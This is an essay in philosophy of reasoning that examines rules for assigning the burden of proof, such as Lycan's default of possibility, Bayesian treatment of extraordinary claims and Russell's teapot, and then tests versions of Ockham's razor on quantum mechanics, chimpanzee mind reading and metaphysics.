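The philosopher Bill Lycan proposed that anyone who says a thing is impossible owes an argument, unless it is obviously impossible. In the debate about free will, compatibilists think people could act freely even if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything they do, and incompatibilists think this is impossible. In a passage that Aijaz and colleagues quote, Lycan calls compatibilism the default "not just about free will but generally, on any topic".

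One counterexample to Lycan's rule is a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. It is not obviously impossible for the digit to be even or for it to be odd, so under the rule we should take both to be possible until somebody shows otherwise. But the digits of pi could not have been different from what they are. If this one is even, it could not have been odd, and vice versa, so one of the two defaults is false.

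Lycan can avoid this result if he means only a dialectical burden, the duty to provide evidence in a discussion. On the attitudinal reading, a person may believe that something is possible without any evidence for it, which Aijaz and colleagues call very controversial. On the dialectical reading, debaters who had to vote today should vote for possibility, given what they already know, and need not look for more support until an opponent brings something new. Someone who insists that the digit cannot be even should therefore speak next. But the compatibilist now needs enough evidence to justify his vote, and the rule excuses him only from adding to it.

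### How plausible the claim already is

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that philosophers and ordinary people share certain principles that need no proof, and that people regard anyone who denies them as a lunatic. Under his rule, the burden of proof falls on whoever opposes common sense. But common sense has sometimes been wrong, as when nearly everyone believed that the Earth stood still. Both sides may also claim that common sense supports them. Near the start of Berkeley's dialogues, Hylas and Philonous agree to accept whichever opinion proves closer to common sense, yet they go on disagreeing for three conversations. Hylas thinks that no sane person doubts the existence of matter, while Philonous says that he sides with ordinary people, who think the real things are the ones they see and feel.

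Aijaz and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that Reid may have thought common sense gives people enough evidence for these beliefs to meet their burden, rather than excusing them from it. On that reading, the rule is only as good as common sense is on the question at hand, and common sense is a better guide to whether there is a table in the room than to whether the Earth moves. The philosopher Jon Williamson makes a related point about philosophical arguments, which people can often resist by simply denying the conclusion. He thinks that appealing to normal, informal standards of what is reasonable can sometimes help.

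#### Existing institutions

Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop, thought there was a presumption in favour of every existing institution and against anything contrary to prevailing opinion. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) explains that he meant existing institutions have a "pre-occupation of the ground" which their opponents must overcome, not that they are probably good. He compared a person with the presumption on his side to soldiers in a strong fort, who may be safe inside but be defeated if they march out to fight in the open.

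Whately himself gave a good counterexample. Someone who wants to abolish a legal restriction must overcome the presumption against change. But they can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so there is also a presumption in favour of removing it, and its defenders must show that it is necessary. Whately recognised that some presumptions are stronger than others, but he relied on common sense to judge which.

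In 1884 Alfred Sidgwick objected, much as Cargile does, that no one has the authority to set such rules for ordinary argument, so a speaker who declines to prove what he says risks only failing to convince his audience. Sidgwick also suspected that a presumption in favour of prevailing opinion was just an appeal to popularity. A defender of Whately could answer that old institutions have at least survived some testing. This is a fair point about an old bridge, which would have collapsed by now if it were badly built, but it has less force for an old tax exemption, which may have lasted because few people noticed it.

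#### Extraordinary claims

The most defensible rule in this group puts the burden on whoever contradicts what people already have good reason to believe. The astronomer Carl Sagan's slogan was "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and Bayes's theorem makes it possible to say how much evidence. A claim with prior probability p has prior odds of p/(1 − p). To bring the odds up to 1, which is to make the claim as likely as not, its supporters need evidence with a Bayes factor of

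(1 − p) / p

If a claim has a prior probability of 0.001, raising it to 50 per cent takes evidence that is 0.999/0.001 = 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Raising it to 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, takes a ratio nine times as large.

| Prior probability | Bayes factor for even odds | Bayes factor for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 891 |
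| 0.001 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 0.000001 | 999,999 | 8,999,991 |

A positive result from a test that never misses, and gives a false alarm once in 999 tries, would bring a claim with a prior of 0.001 to even odds. Three independent pieces of evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 each would do slightly better, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. They must be independent because a hundred people who report flying saucers after reading the same newspaper story do not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

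Pigliucci and Boudry use this reasoning to explain why people who believe that aliens visit the Earth bear the burden of proof. They mention that even sceptics leave a small share of reported UFOs unexplained after investigation, at most 10 per cent. Investigators often have little time and poor records, so we should expect some unexplained cases even if no alien has ever come here, though believers sometimes fault sceptics for not explaining them. If we should expect about as many unexplained cases whether or not aliens visit, the Bayes factor is close to 1.

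Pigliucci and Boudry also warn their fellow sceptics not to set p at zero, because then no evidence could change their minds. For instance, they think there may now be enough evidence of a limited effect from acupuncture to make rejecting it outright unreasonable, though they see no reason to believe in *qi*, the energy that traditional theory uses to explain it.

A rule that places the burden on whoever makes the less probable claim is only as reliable as the prior probability used to apply it. Pigliucci and Boudry imagine a ufologist who has read so many reports that he now thinks any unexplained light in the sky is probably a spaceship. By his estimate, the burden falls on the astronomers. Pigliucci and Boudry reply that the relevant experts should set the prior, but this raises other problems.

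Once the believer and the sceptic agree on the prior p and on the Bayes factor, they have agreed on how probable the claim is, and saying that one of them "has the burden" seems to add nothing. For example, Pigliucci and Boudry say that the burden over man-made climate change used to lie with the scientists who argued for it and has now shifted to those who deny it. One could say instead that the evidence has made man-made climate change far more probable.

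### What a mistake would cost

A burden is *prudential* if people assign it because one kind of error is worse than another. In a *false positive*, someone accepts a false hypothesis, as when a smoke alarm goes off without a fire. In a *false negative*, someone fails to accept a true hypothesis, as when the alarm stays silent during a fire. Manufacturers make smoke alarms oversensitive because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts try harder to avoid false positives, because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one.

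Under the *precautionary principle*, if people suspect that a new policy or product is harmful, the burden of proof falls on those who say it is not.

In an example from Dare and Kingsbury, a handyman comes to clear Tim's upstairs gutters and finds that his ladder is too short. Tim offers to lend him one, the handyman asks whether it is safe, and Tim says it is. Under the assertion rule, Tim has to prove this because he asserted it. Dare and Kingsbury agree that the burden is Tim's, but think the reason is the consequences of a mistake: "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls". Their explanation also covers the case in which Tim says nothing and the handyman remarks that the ladder looks unsafe. The handyman is then the one making an assertion, but Tim should still check the ladder before anyone climbs it.

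Their remark even supplies numbers. Let p be the probability that the ladder will give way. If the handyman refuses a sound ladder, the cost is one dirty gutter. If he climbs a bad one, the cost is a fall, which counts for as much as a hundred dirty gutters. He should refuse when

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 1, that is, when p > 1/101

This threshold is about 1 per cent. Suppose the ladder is old and p, the chance that it breaks, is 3 per cent. The handyman should refuse to climb it, but he should also believe that it would very probably have held him. Possible harm can justify an action without justifying the matching belief, because how badly a fall would hurt him doesn't affect how strong the ladder is. Walton gives a similar example of a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were loaded, but he would be foolish to bet at even odds that it is.

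One difficulty for cost rules is that doing nothing can also be dangerous. A new food preservative may be harmful, but without it more people may get food poisoning, so each side can present itself as the cautious one. A defender of the precautionary principle can answer that we should weigh both dangers, multiplying the severity of each by its probability. This is sensible, but the probabilities may be exactly what the parties disagree about. In their example of mobile phones and cancer, Pigliucci and Boudry want policymakers to consider how implausible it is that such weak radiation causes cancer, as well as how bad cancer is. They warn that policy could otherwise become paralysed.

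The parties may also disagree about which mistake would be worse. Senator Joseph McCarthy, who accused many Americans of communist sympathies in the 1950s, once treated a person as suspect because nothing in the files disproved the person's "Communist connections". Pigliucci and Boudry object that it is much worse to ruin an innocent person than to miss a real communist. McCarthy presumably thought the reverse, and answering him requires an argument about how great a threat communism was to the United States.

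### The presumption of atheism

Philosophers have applied nearly all of these rules to the existence of God. In *The Presumption of Atheism*, first published in 1972, the English philosopher Antony Flew compared the debate to a trial in which the believer, like a prosecutor, must prove his case. He used "atheist" unusually broadly, to mean anyone who does not believe in God, including people who have no opinion. He justified the presumption by arguing that anyone who claims to know that God exists needs good grounds for the claim.

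Under Flew's definition, the believer's failure to prove the case supports only a limited conclusion: nobody may treat the existence of God as established, and people who had no opinion may continue to have none. Flew's reason also applies to anyone who says that there is no God, since this claim needs grounds too. The comparison with a trial adds little support, because the legal presumption rests largely on the harm of punishing innocent people, and losing an argument about God does not lead to punishment.

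The philosopher Michael Scriven wrote in 1966, in a passage that Dare and Kingsbury quote, that "Atheism is obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence", and that justifying it does not require a proof that God does not exist. If atheism here means believing that there is no God, Scriven has to explain how a lack of evidence for something can oblige people to believe that it does not exist.

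The form of a claim does not explain why one side should bear the burden of proof. "There is no God" is as much an assertion as "there is a God", and an atheist can put it positively by saying that everything that exists is part of nature. The philosopher Brian Garvey argued in 2010 that the two sides also disagree about why the universe exists and is as it is. Believers hold that God is the reason, while atheists are committed to there being some other reason or none.

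Lycan's default about impossibility is even worse. Many theologians define God as a being who exists necessarily if he exists at all. In the logic of necessity that philosophers use most often, if it is possible that such a God exists, then he does, and if it is possible that he doesn't exist, then he doesn't. Neither possibility is obviously absurd, so someone who accepted both by default could prove both that God exists and that he doesn't.

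Whately's rule favours different sides in different places. He held that a man who grows up in a Christian country has a presumption in favour of his Christian beliefs, and by the same rule a man who grows up among atheists has one in favour of atheism. Whately did not think the presumption was always good to have, since a man who takes his beliefs for granted may never look for the reasons behind them.

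Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, compared the consequences of being wrong about God. Someone who believes in God and is wrong loses little, but someone who doesn't believe and is wrong may face eternal punishment. Pigliucci and Boudry ask why one should assume that God would punish unbelievers, when he might forgive them or even admire their critical thinking. The threat of punishment comes from a particular Christian theology, whose truth is part of the dispute. Even if Pascal is right about the consequences, he has given people a motive to go to church and try to acquire the belief, but he hasn't made God's existence more probable.

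#### Russell's teapot

In an essay written in 1952 and published after his death, Bertrand Russell imagined claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars. If he added that it was too small for any telescope to detect, nobody could disprove the claim. But if he went on to say that people had no right to doubt it, they would rightly think he was talking nonsense. Russell was answering believers who thought that sceptics had to disprove religious doctrines. His analogy succeeds against them because being hard to refute does not make a claim more credible.

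People often use Russell's teapot to argue that we should disbelieve in God rather than suspend judgement. Almost everyone thinks the teapot isn't there. If God is in the same position, it seems we should think that God doesn't exist either.

Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, replied in a 2014 interview that we have a great deal of evidence against the teapot. As far as we know, it could be in orbit only if some country with a space programme had put it there. No such country would waste its money that way, and if one had, the launch would have been widely reported. On his account, we disbelieve in the teapot because of what we know about teapots and rockets, not because disbelief is the default position. Four years later, the company SpaceX sent a sports car into orbit around the Sun, which counts against Plantinga's confidence that nobody would launch something so frivolous, though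 the launch was widely reported, as he would have expected. Russell wrote before anyone had put anything into orbit, so the teapot was, if anything, less likely then.

The Christian philosopher Peter van Inwagen called Russell's teapot a fine piece of rhetoric, but thought its logical form unclear and the argument far from cogent once one tries to make it clear. The missing premise is hard to find. "Disbelieve anything for which you have no evidence" would cover God, but it would also require us to disbelieve both that the uncalculated digit of pi is even and that it is odd. "Disbelieve anything as improbable as the teapot" is much safer, but a believer will deny that God is that improbable. In 1958 Russell wrote that he thought the Christian God "just as unlikely". He may have been right, but he would need a different argument to show it.

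#### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Scriven's rule does hold in some cases. Suppose that someone looks for evidence of a hypothesis. Let d be the probability of finding some if the hypothesis is true, and f the probability of finding something that looks like evidence if the hypothesis is false. If the search finds nothing, the Bayes factor for the hypothesis is

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

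This is below 1 whenever d is greater than f. So failing to find evidence counts against a hypothesis when the search was more likely to succeed if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, and it counts heavily only when d is close to 1.

In one of Walton's examples, the FBI investigates whether Bob is a Soviet spy and finds nothing. Suppose a thorough investigation turns up something suspicious about 95 per cent of spies and 5 per cent of innocent people. The Bayes factor for Bob being a spy is then 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, which lowers a prior probability of 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If a hasty investigation catches only 10 per cent of spies, the Bayes factor is 0.90/0.95, and the probability barely changes. Walton thinks a thorough investigation makes it reasonable to conclude, at least tentatively, that Bob is not a spy. He adds that the investigation could be called positive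 evidence, since it has not left anybody ignorant.

Pigliucci and Boudry explain that gaps in the fossil record do little to weaken the theory of evolution because fossils form only in rare conditions. Biologists would expect to find no trace of many intermediate species even if all of them had lived. By contrast, if spacecraft had landed on Earth, somebody should have obtained clear footage or a piece of one after more than sixty years of reported visits.

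Russell made his teapot too small for any telescope to find, so d is zero for a telescope search. Astronomers' failure to find the teapot is therefore not evidence against it. Plantinga's remark about the news refers to a different search, which probably would have found something if the teapot existed.

Whether a lack of evidence for God would count against his existence depends on what we would expect to find if he existed. Believers sometimes say that God has reasons to stay hidden, perhaps because he wants people to seek him freely. Pigliucci and Boudry would accept such an explanation only if it had some independent motivation. They reject ufologists' claims of government cover-ups because those claims serve only to explain why the evidence is missing. A believer who already had grounds for thinking that God values free faith is in a better position than one who thought of it after the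 search had failed. Even so, anyone who would take a clear sign as evidence for God must think such a sign is more likely if he exists than if he doesn't, and so must count the failure to find one as evidence against him, though perhaps very weak evidence.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's objection to all three kinds of rule

Sinnott-Armstrong, who draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer for lessons from law, thinks philosophy needs rules about the burden of proof to resolve many of its classic issues. He finds that none of these three kinds of rule helps, so he says it is difficult to see how philosophers could resolve many of the most important of these issues.

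His conclusion about the rules seems right for questions such as the existence of God, where the parties disagree about the prior probability and no court has to reach a verdict. It is less clear that philosophers need a rule that favours one side. If Dare and Kingsbury are right that everyone in philosophy owes reasons, then a question stays open when neither side proves its case, and settling it by rule would not show which side was right.

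## What Ockham's razor counts

When no rule about the burden of proof settles a dispute, people often turn to Ockham's razor and prefer the theory that posits less. But a theory can posit fewer things than its rival and still need more laws, so each side can use the razor to support its own theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on simplicity distinguishes *parsimony*, which is having few things or few kinds of thing, from *elegance*, which is having few or simple laws. It illustrates the difference with the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Rather than revise the laws, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. The extra planet made astronomy less parsimonious but kept its laws equally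 elegant.

Keeping the existing laws is not always the better choice. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

### Things and kinds of thing

A theory is *quantitatively* parsimonious if it posits few individual things, and *qualitatively* parsimonious if it posits few kinds of thing. A zoologist who says that there are a thousand more tigers than anyone thought posits many new animals but no new kind. One who reports a single unicorn posits a new kind of animal, and most people would want much better evidence for the unicorn than for the tigers.

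The American philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1973 that qualitative parsimony is good in a theory, but he saw no presumption in favour of the quantitative sort. The difference mattered to him because he believed that every way a world could be is a way that some world is, so that there are countless worlds besides ours. He could say that he was only asking people to believe in more things of a kind they already accepted. A critic might answer that a world nobody could reach or observe is a new kind of thing.

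Daniel Nolan defended quantitative parsimony in 1997 with an example from chemistry, which Baron and Tallant, in *Do not revise Ockham’s razor without necessity*, take up. Two volumes of hydrogen combine with one volume of oxygen to make two volumes of steam. The Italian scientist Amedeo Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of particles. There are then twice as many particles of steam as there were of oxygen, and every particle of steam has some oxygen in it. So each oxygen particle must have split in two, which means that it had at least two atoms. But the measurements fit larger numbers just as well:

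2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O

2H₄ + O₄ → 2H₄O₂

The same pattern works with eight atoms in each particle of hydrogen and oxygen, or with 1,024. All these hypotheses posit the same two kinds of atom, so qualitative parsimony gives no reason to prefer one over another. Avogadro chose two atoms, and Nolan thinks that choosing eight thousand would have produced "an arbitrary and bad theory".

A follower of Lewis could agree that the theory is bad but say the fault is its arbitrary choice of number, since there is no reason to pick eight thousand over sixteen million. Baron and Tallant accept that the larger numbers are arbitrary, but think that positing more atoms is a separate fault. We cannot tell from this example who is right, because the smallest number that works is also the only one that isn't arbitrary.

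Counting kinds has its own difficulty because people can divide the world into kinds in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article asks whether a new subatomic particle is a new kind of thing if it is only a new arrangement of parts physicists already know. It also suggests that some kinds should count for more than others, since a new kind of matter seems to need far more justification than a new subspecies of spider.

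The comparison is clear only when one theory posits everything its rival does and something more. This is less common than it sounds. Lavoisier appealed to the razor when he rejected phlogiston, but his own chemistry added oxygen and caloric, a weightless fluid of heat, so neither theory's list of substances contained the other's.

### Counting only fundamental things

Some philosophers think the razor should ignore anything that exists only because of something more basic, as a table exists because of its particles. They call such things *derivative* and the basic ones *fundamental*. Jonathan Schaffer's version of the razor, which he named the *Laser*, forbids multiplying fundamental entities without necessity. Thunder (2021), in *There is no reason to replace the Razor with the Laser*, points out that the Laser also needs a second clause that allows multiplying derivative entities freely.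 Without that clause, anyone who obeyed the ordinary razor would also obey the Laser.

Schaffer argues for the Laser with a story about two scientists. Esther has a successful theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that all of Esther's particles consist of 10 types of string in different combinations. Feng's theory has 110 types of thing in total to Esther's 100, so the ordinary razor favours Esther's. Schaffer finds this absurd, because Feng's theory looks like a model of scientific progress. The Laser compares only the fundamental types, 10 against 100, and favours Feng's.

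Baron and Tallant reply that Feng's theory is also deeper and more unified than Esther's, so a defender of the ordinary razor can say that these merits outweigh the addition of the strings. Thunder thinks this misses part of Schaffer's intuition, which is that the strings don't count against the theory at all. He suspects that the intuition comes from Schaffer's description of Feng's idea as a moment of genius, which leads readers to assume that the strings exist, in which case it was necessary to posit them. Thunder removes the praise and compares a theory of 100 fundamental entities with a theory of 10 fundamental and 100 derivative ones. People who already like the Laser will find the second theory simpler, people who like the ordinary razor will find the first simpler, and anyone undecided has no new reason to choose.

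Baron and Tallant's main argument against the Laser is that scientists do count derivative things. In the 1950s biologists wanted to explain why regions separated by natural barriers usually have different species, and why there are exceptions. Madeira, for instance, shares 40 per cent of its native species with North Africa, across 400 miles of ocean. The standard theory, from Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, was that species spread gradually and occasionally made an unlikely crossing. Léon Croizat added that the land itself had moved. His critics objected that he was inventing a new kind of thing, for which there was then no independent evidence. Tectonic plates consist of rock and are certainly not fundamental, so the Laser would not have counted them against his theory.

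This shows that scientists counted the plates, but it is an awkward example of why they should, because Baron and Tallant want principles of theory choice to agree with *successful* episodes in science, and later evidence for continental drift vindicated Croizat. Their other example, Avogadro's, is better because he was right to posit only two atoms in each particle of hydrogen or oxygen. Atoms, like plates, are not fundamental, since they have parts.

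### Silence and denial

People who agree on what to count can still disagree about what the razor allows them to conclude. When A is enough to explain something, someone using Sober's razor of silence does not assert a further claim B, while someone using his razor of denial concludes that B is false. In his entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sober notes that John Stuart Mill's defence of the razor supports only silence. Mill argued that there is no point in explaining an event by A and B when A is enough, which gives no reason to think that B is false.

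Probability theory shows why silence is so much easier to defend. For any A and B,

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

So A alone is always at least as probable as "A and B" or "A and not B". A person who stays silent about B takes no additional risk of being wrong. But a person who denies B needs "A and not B" to be more probable than "A and B", and the equation does not show which is more probable.

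Suppose someone hears a shower in the night and finds the road wet in the morning. The shower is enough to explain the wet road, so the explanation need not mention the street-cleaning lorry, which also leaves the road wet. But if the lorry comes six nights in seven, whatever the weather, "a shower and no lorry" is only one-sixth as probable as "a shower and a lorry", even though it posits less. To deny that the lorry came, the person would need to know something about its timetable.

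The lack of proof on either side therefore supports the razor of silence but not, by itself, the razor of denial. If nobody has shown that B exists and the evidence fits equally well without it, people can leave B out of their explanations. To say that B does not exist, they need a reason to think it improbable. Some philosophers hold that simplicity is such a reason, but that claim needs its own defence. Philonous's remark that he saw no reason to believe in matter supports, by itself, only silence about it.

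### Worlds and postulates in quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is an unusually good test of the razor because several theories predict the same results for nearly every experiment anyone has done but posit very different things.

Physicists describe a particle's state with a *wavefunction*, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. An electron's wavefunction can combine two locations in a *superposition*. If the equation applies to everything, a detector that measures the electron's location should end up in a superposition too, registering both places. But people only ever see one result. Textbooks deal with this by adding a rule that a measurement makes the wavefunction collapse to a single outcome, without saying exactly what counts as a measurement.

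Three families of theory try to do without this rule:

- In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the wavefunction never collapses. Both results occur, each in its own branch of reality. This is the *many-worlds* interpretation.
- *Collapse theories* change the equation so that wavefunctions collapse without anyone measuring them, very rarely for a single particle but almost at once for something as large as a detector.
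- David Bohm's theory of 1952 keeps the Schrödinger equation and adds particles that always have definite positions. The wavefunction guides their motion.

The table compares them on four measures. It draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entries *Collapse Theories* and *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), the latter of which the physicist Lev Vaidman revised in June 2026.

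| Measure | Many worlds | Collapse theories | Bohm's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic laws | The Schrödinger equation | The Schrödinger equation with extra random, nonlinear terms | The Schrödinger equation and a law for the particles |
| New constants of nature | None | Some | None |
| Fundamental kinds of thing | The quantum state | The quantum state (some versions add more) | The quantum state and particles |
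| Worlds | A vast number | One | One |

Many worlds ranks first or ties for first on every row except the bottom one, where it ranks last by far. Its defenders therefore count laws or fundamental kinds, while its critics count worlds.

*Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (Krizek, 2017) collects examples from both sides. The physicist Anton Zeilinger asks why anyone should invent so many worlds when other interpretations do the same job without them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves answers that many worlds adds nothing at the fundamental level, and that its fundamental ontology is smaller than that of theories like Bohm's. In effect, she uses the Laser. Nicolas Gisin, another physicist, recalls that when he objected to many worlds on grounds of economy, somebody told him that the razor should apply to the Schrödinger equation and not to the physical world.

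*Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) compares the complaint that there are too many worlds to rejecting Copernicus's astronomy because it would be extravagant for every star to be a sun, perhaps with planets of its own. The comparison shows that positing a large number of things is not enough to refute a theory. But astronomers can observe other stars, while nobody has observed another branch of the wavefunction.

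A defender of many worlds may say that the branches need no separate evidence, because they follow from an equation that physicists already accept. The philosopher Karen Bennett has an argument for the Laser, which Thunder discusses, that would support this reply. If A entails B, then

P(A) = P(A and B)

So once someone accepts the equation and the claim that it applies to everything, the worlds do not make the theory less probable. Thunder objects that the equality works in both directions. Suppose a physicist gives A a probability of 0.7, then learns that A entails B, which she finds hard to believe. She may reasonably lower her probability for A. P(A) and P(A and B) are still equal, but both are now below 0.7. The theorem does not show whether doubts about the worlds should count against the equation.

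Counting postulates also favours many worlds less than it first appears. Quantum mechanics uses a formula called the Born rule to give each possible result a probability. On the many-worlds view, every result occurs, so it is unclear what these probabilities mean. According to *Combining Bohm and Everett* (2012), it is controversial whether anyone has derived the Born rule from Everett's theory. His followers could add the rule as a postulate, but they would then lose some of the economy they claim.

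Vaidman makes a related concession in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on many worlds. He divides the interpretation into a mathematical theory of the quantum state and an account of how this state corresponds to what people experience. The Schrödinger equation alone does not explain why people see definite results, so the second part has a lot to explain. In Bohm's theory the second part is very short, since the positions of the particles directly give the single familiar world. But the theory has to assume particles and a law under which distant particles can affect each other instantly. Oliver Passon, whom Krizek also quotes, defends these assumptions by pointing out that Bohm's theory adds an equation but removes the postulates about measurement.

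Krizek concludes that the razor does not apply to this dispute, because simplicity has no agreed measure and using the razor is a matter of taste. This goes a little too far, since people can usually say which theory does better on any one row of the table. They disagree about which rows matter and how to weigh them, and the razor's instruction to posit less gives no guidance on that.

Physicists have not settled the question. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, which e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and received over 1,100 responses. The Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views that goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg and keeps the collapse on measurement, was chosen by 36 per cent. Another 17 per cent preferred views on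 which quantum mechanics concerns only information, 15 per cent chose many worlds, 7 per cent Bohm's theory and 4 per cent collapse theories. Only 24 per cent thought their favourite was correct, while the others considered it adequate or a useful tool. One respondent, the philosopher Décio Krause, called Copenhagen "the simplest we have".

*Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same support for Copenhagen, 35.7 per cent of 1,675 respondents, and 11 per cent support for many worlds. It was an open online survey, and neither result is a precise estimate of what all physicists think.

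Evidence may yet decide between some of these theories. Collapse theories predict slightly different results from standard quantum mechanics, and experiments have ruled out some values of the new constants they introduce. In 2025 a group of physicists argued that their measurements of particles tunnelling through barriers did not fit Bohm's theory. Wogan (2026), in *Experiment that may or may not disprove Bohmian mechanics continues to spark debate*, reported that physicists were still debating this a year later. When two theories predict different results, other things are not equal, and an experiment is a better way to choose between them than the razor.

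### Do chimpanzees read minds?

Psychologists call it *mind reading* when an animal forms beliefs about what another animal sees, wants or believes. Some have used parsimony to argue that chimpanzees do not do this, and others to argue that they do.

Alicia Melis, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published an experiment in 2006 in which chimpanzees competed with people for food. If the experimenter saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for the food, she took it away. The chimpanzees adapted by reaching in ways she could not detect. They may have worked out what she could see. But they may only have learned which of their actions succeed when a person behaves in a certain way, without thinking about what was in her mind.

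Derek Povinelli and his colleagues count the abilities that an explanation assumes. They prefer the explanation without mind reading because it assumes only that chimpanzees can keep track of behaviour, which everyone accepts. Tomasello and Call count the explanations needed to cover all the experiments. They reply that the sceptics need a different story about behaviour for every new experiment, while the single hypothesis that chimpanzees know what others see covers them all.

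Suppose a chimpanzee responds to three signs that a person is watching, such as open eyes, and each sign can lead to any of three actions, such as waiting. If the chimpanzee has learned a direct link from every sign to every action, it needs 3 × 3 = 9 links. If every sign instead leads to one belief, "she can see me", and that belief leads to every action, it needs only 3 + 3 = 6. With one sign and one action, however, the direct route takes one link and the route through a belief takes two. So mind reading can look like the simpler explanation across many experiments even if it looks more complex in each one.

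The sceptics reply that the intermediate state does not have to be a belief about seeing. A category like "facing this way with nothing in between" would save just as many links, and it concerns only what the chimpanzee can observe. Counting links therefore shows that chimpanzees might benefit from some intermediate state, but not that they read minds.

Others count evolutionary changes. Biologists who reconstruct family trees often prefer the tree that requires the fewest changes, which is why they infer that the common ancestor of all birds had wings. The primatologist Frans de Waal reasons similarly about empathy. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do it because they feel empathy. Fewer changes are needed if both species inherited empathy from their common ancestor than if chimpanzees came to comfort their young for some other reason. Sober's entry accepts that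 the human case raises the probability of empathy in chimpanzees, but this does not make it highly probable. Similarly, the silent bulb did not make a blown fuse the likelier cause of the dark lamp.

According to Sober, the sceptics about mind reading rely on the razor of silence. They say that the experiments do not require the extra ability, which leaves open whether chimpanzees have it. In his *canon* of 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Readers have often taken this rule as a version of Ockham's razor, though Morgan disagreed. Sober reads it as a stronger rule of denial, under which one should conclude that the higher faculty is absent. Morgan thought the rule followed from Darwin's theory of natural selection, so he at least saw that denial needed support from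 outside the experiments. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, by contrast, left inner states out of his explanations without denying that they exist.

### When rival theories can express the same facts

In physics and psychology, a new experiment may eventually make an appeal to simplicity unnecessary. Willard argues in *Against simplicity* (2013) that metaphysicians, who study what exists in the most general sense, are in a worse position.

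Willard discusses a method from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. A metaphysician starts with the best theory of the world, which is physics, and translates it into formal logic. She then works out what must exist for the translated sentences to be true. Physicists constantly use numbers, so a *platonist*, who believes that numbers exist, translates physics into sentences that refer to them. A *nominalist* denies that numbers exist and looks for a translation that avoids them.

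Each side first tries to show that the other's translation leaves something out. Willard thinks they usually find after a few exchanges that both translations can express the same physical facts. They appeal to simplicity only after reaching this tie. But by then they agree about all of physics, so no observation will confirm one theory over the other. Metaphysicians also can't point to a record of simple theories that turned out to be right, as scientists might, because their old disputes rarely end. Willard concludes that they must either find a reason within metaphysics for valuing simplicity, which would mean giving up Quine's method, or admit that their preference for it is not a metaphysical reason.

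There is a further problem, which is that the result of the count can depend on the language each side has chosen. Take the fact that there are exactly two apples on a table. A platonist can write that the number of apples is 2. A nominalist can say the same thing about the apples without mentioning a number:

∃x ∃y (Ax ∧ Ay ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Az → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

The nominalist can say that there are two apples by saying that there is an apple and a different apple, and every apple is one of these. This commits her only to apples, so it is more parsimonious than the platonist's sentence, but it is also longer, and it gets longer still as the number of apples increases. With twelve apples, she needs 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 clauses just to say that they are all different, while the platonist only has to replace "2" with "12".

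The nominalist could introduce a single symbol that means "there are exactly twelve", which would make her sentence about as short as the platonist's. This should not make her theory more likely to be true, since the sentence's meaning has not changed. Thunder uses the same reasoning to argue that people comparing theories should count only the concepts that each theory leaves undefined.

That helps, but somebody still has to decide which concepts are basic. In the logic of parts and wholes, one can take "part" as basic and define two things as overlapping if they have a part in common. One can equally well take "overlap" as basic and define x as part of y if everything that overlaps x also overlaps y. Each language has one basic concept, and a claim that is short in one may be long in the other.

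## Why a simpler theory might be more probable

Even if two disputants agree on what to count and that one theory posits less than the other, they still need a reason to think the simpler theory is more likely to be true. Simple theories are easier to understand and use, but they can still be false.

### What probability theory guarantees

"A and B" is never more probable than A. This follows directly from the *conjunction rule*, which also lies behind the razor of silence.

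Brenner points out in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics* that this rule also covers metaphysical claims, even if they are necessarily true or necessarily false, because the probabilities measure how confident a person should be. For example, Brenner does not know the billionth digit of pi, but he is more confident that it is even than that it is 3, even though the digit could not have been different.

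The rule does not rank rivals that contradict each other, such as "A and B" and "A and not B". As in the example of the street-cleaning lorry, the theory that denies B is more probable only if B, given A, is less than 50 per cent probable. Counting what each theory posits does not show whether this is so. In *Ockham's Razors*, a review of a 2015 book by Elliott Sober, Velasco says he is nearly certain that there is an ant within 100 feet of his front door, although he has no direct evidence of one at the moment. He is also sure that no gremlins are bowling in his attic, although they would explain a noise up there very well.

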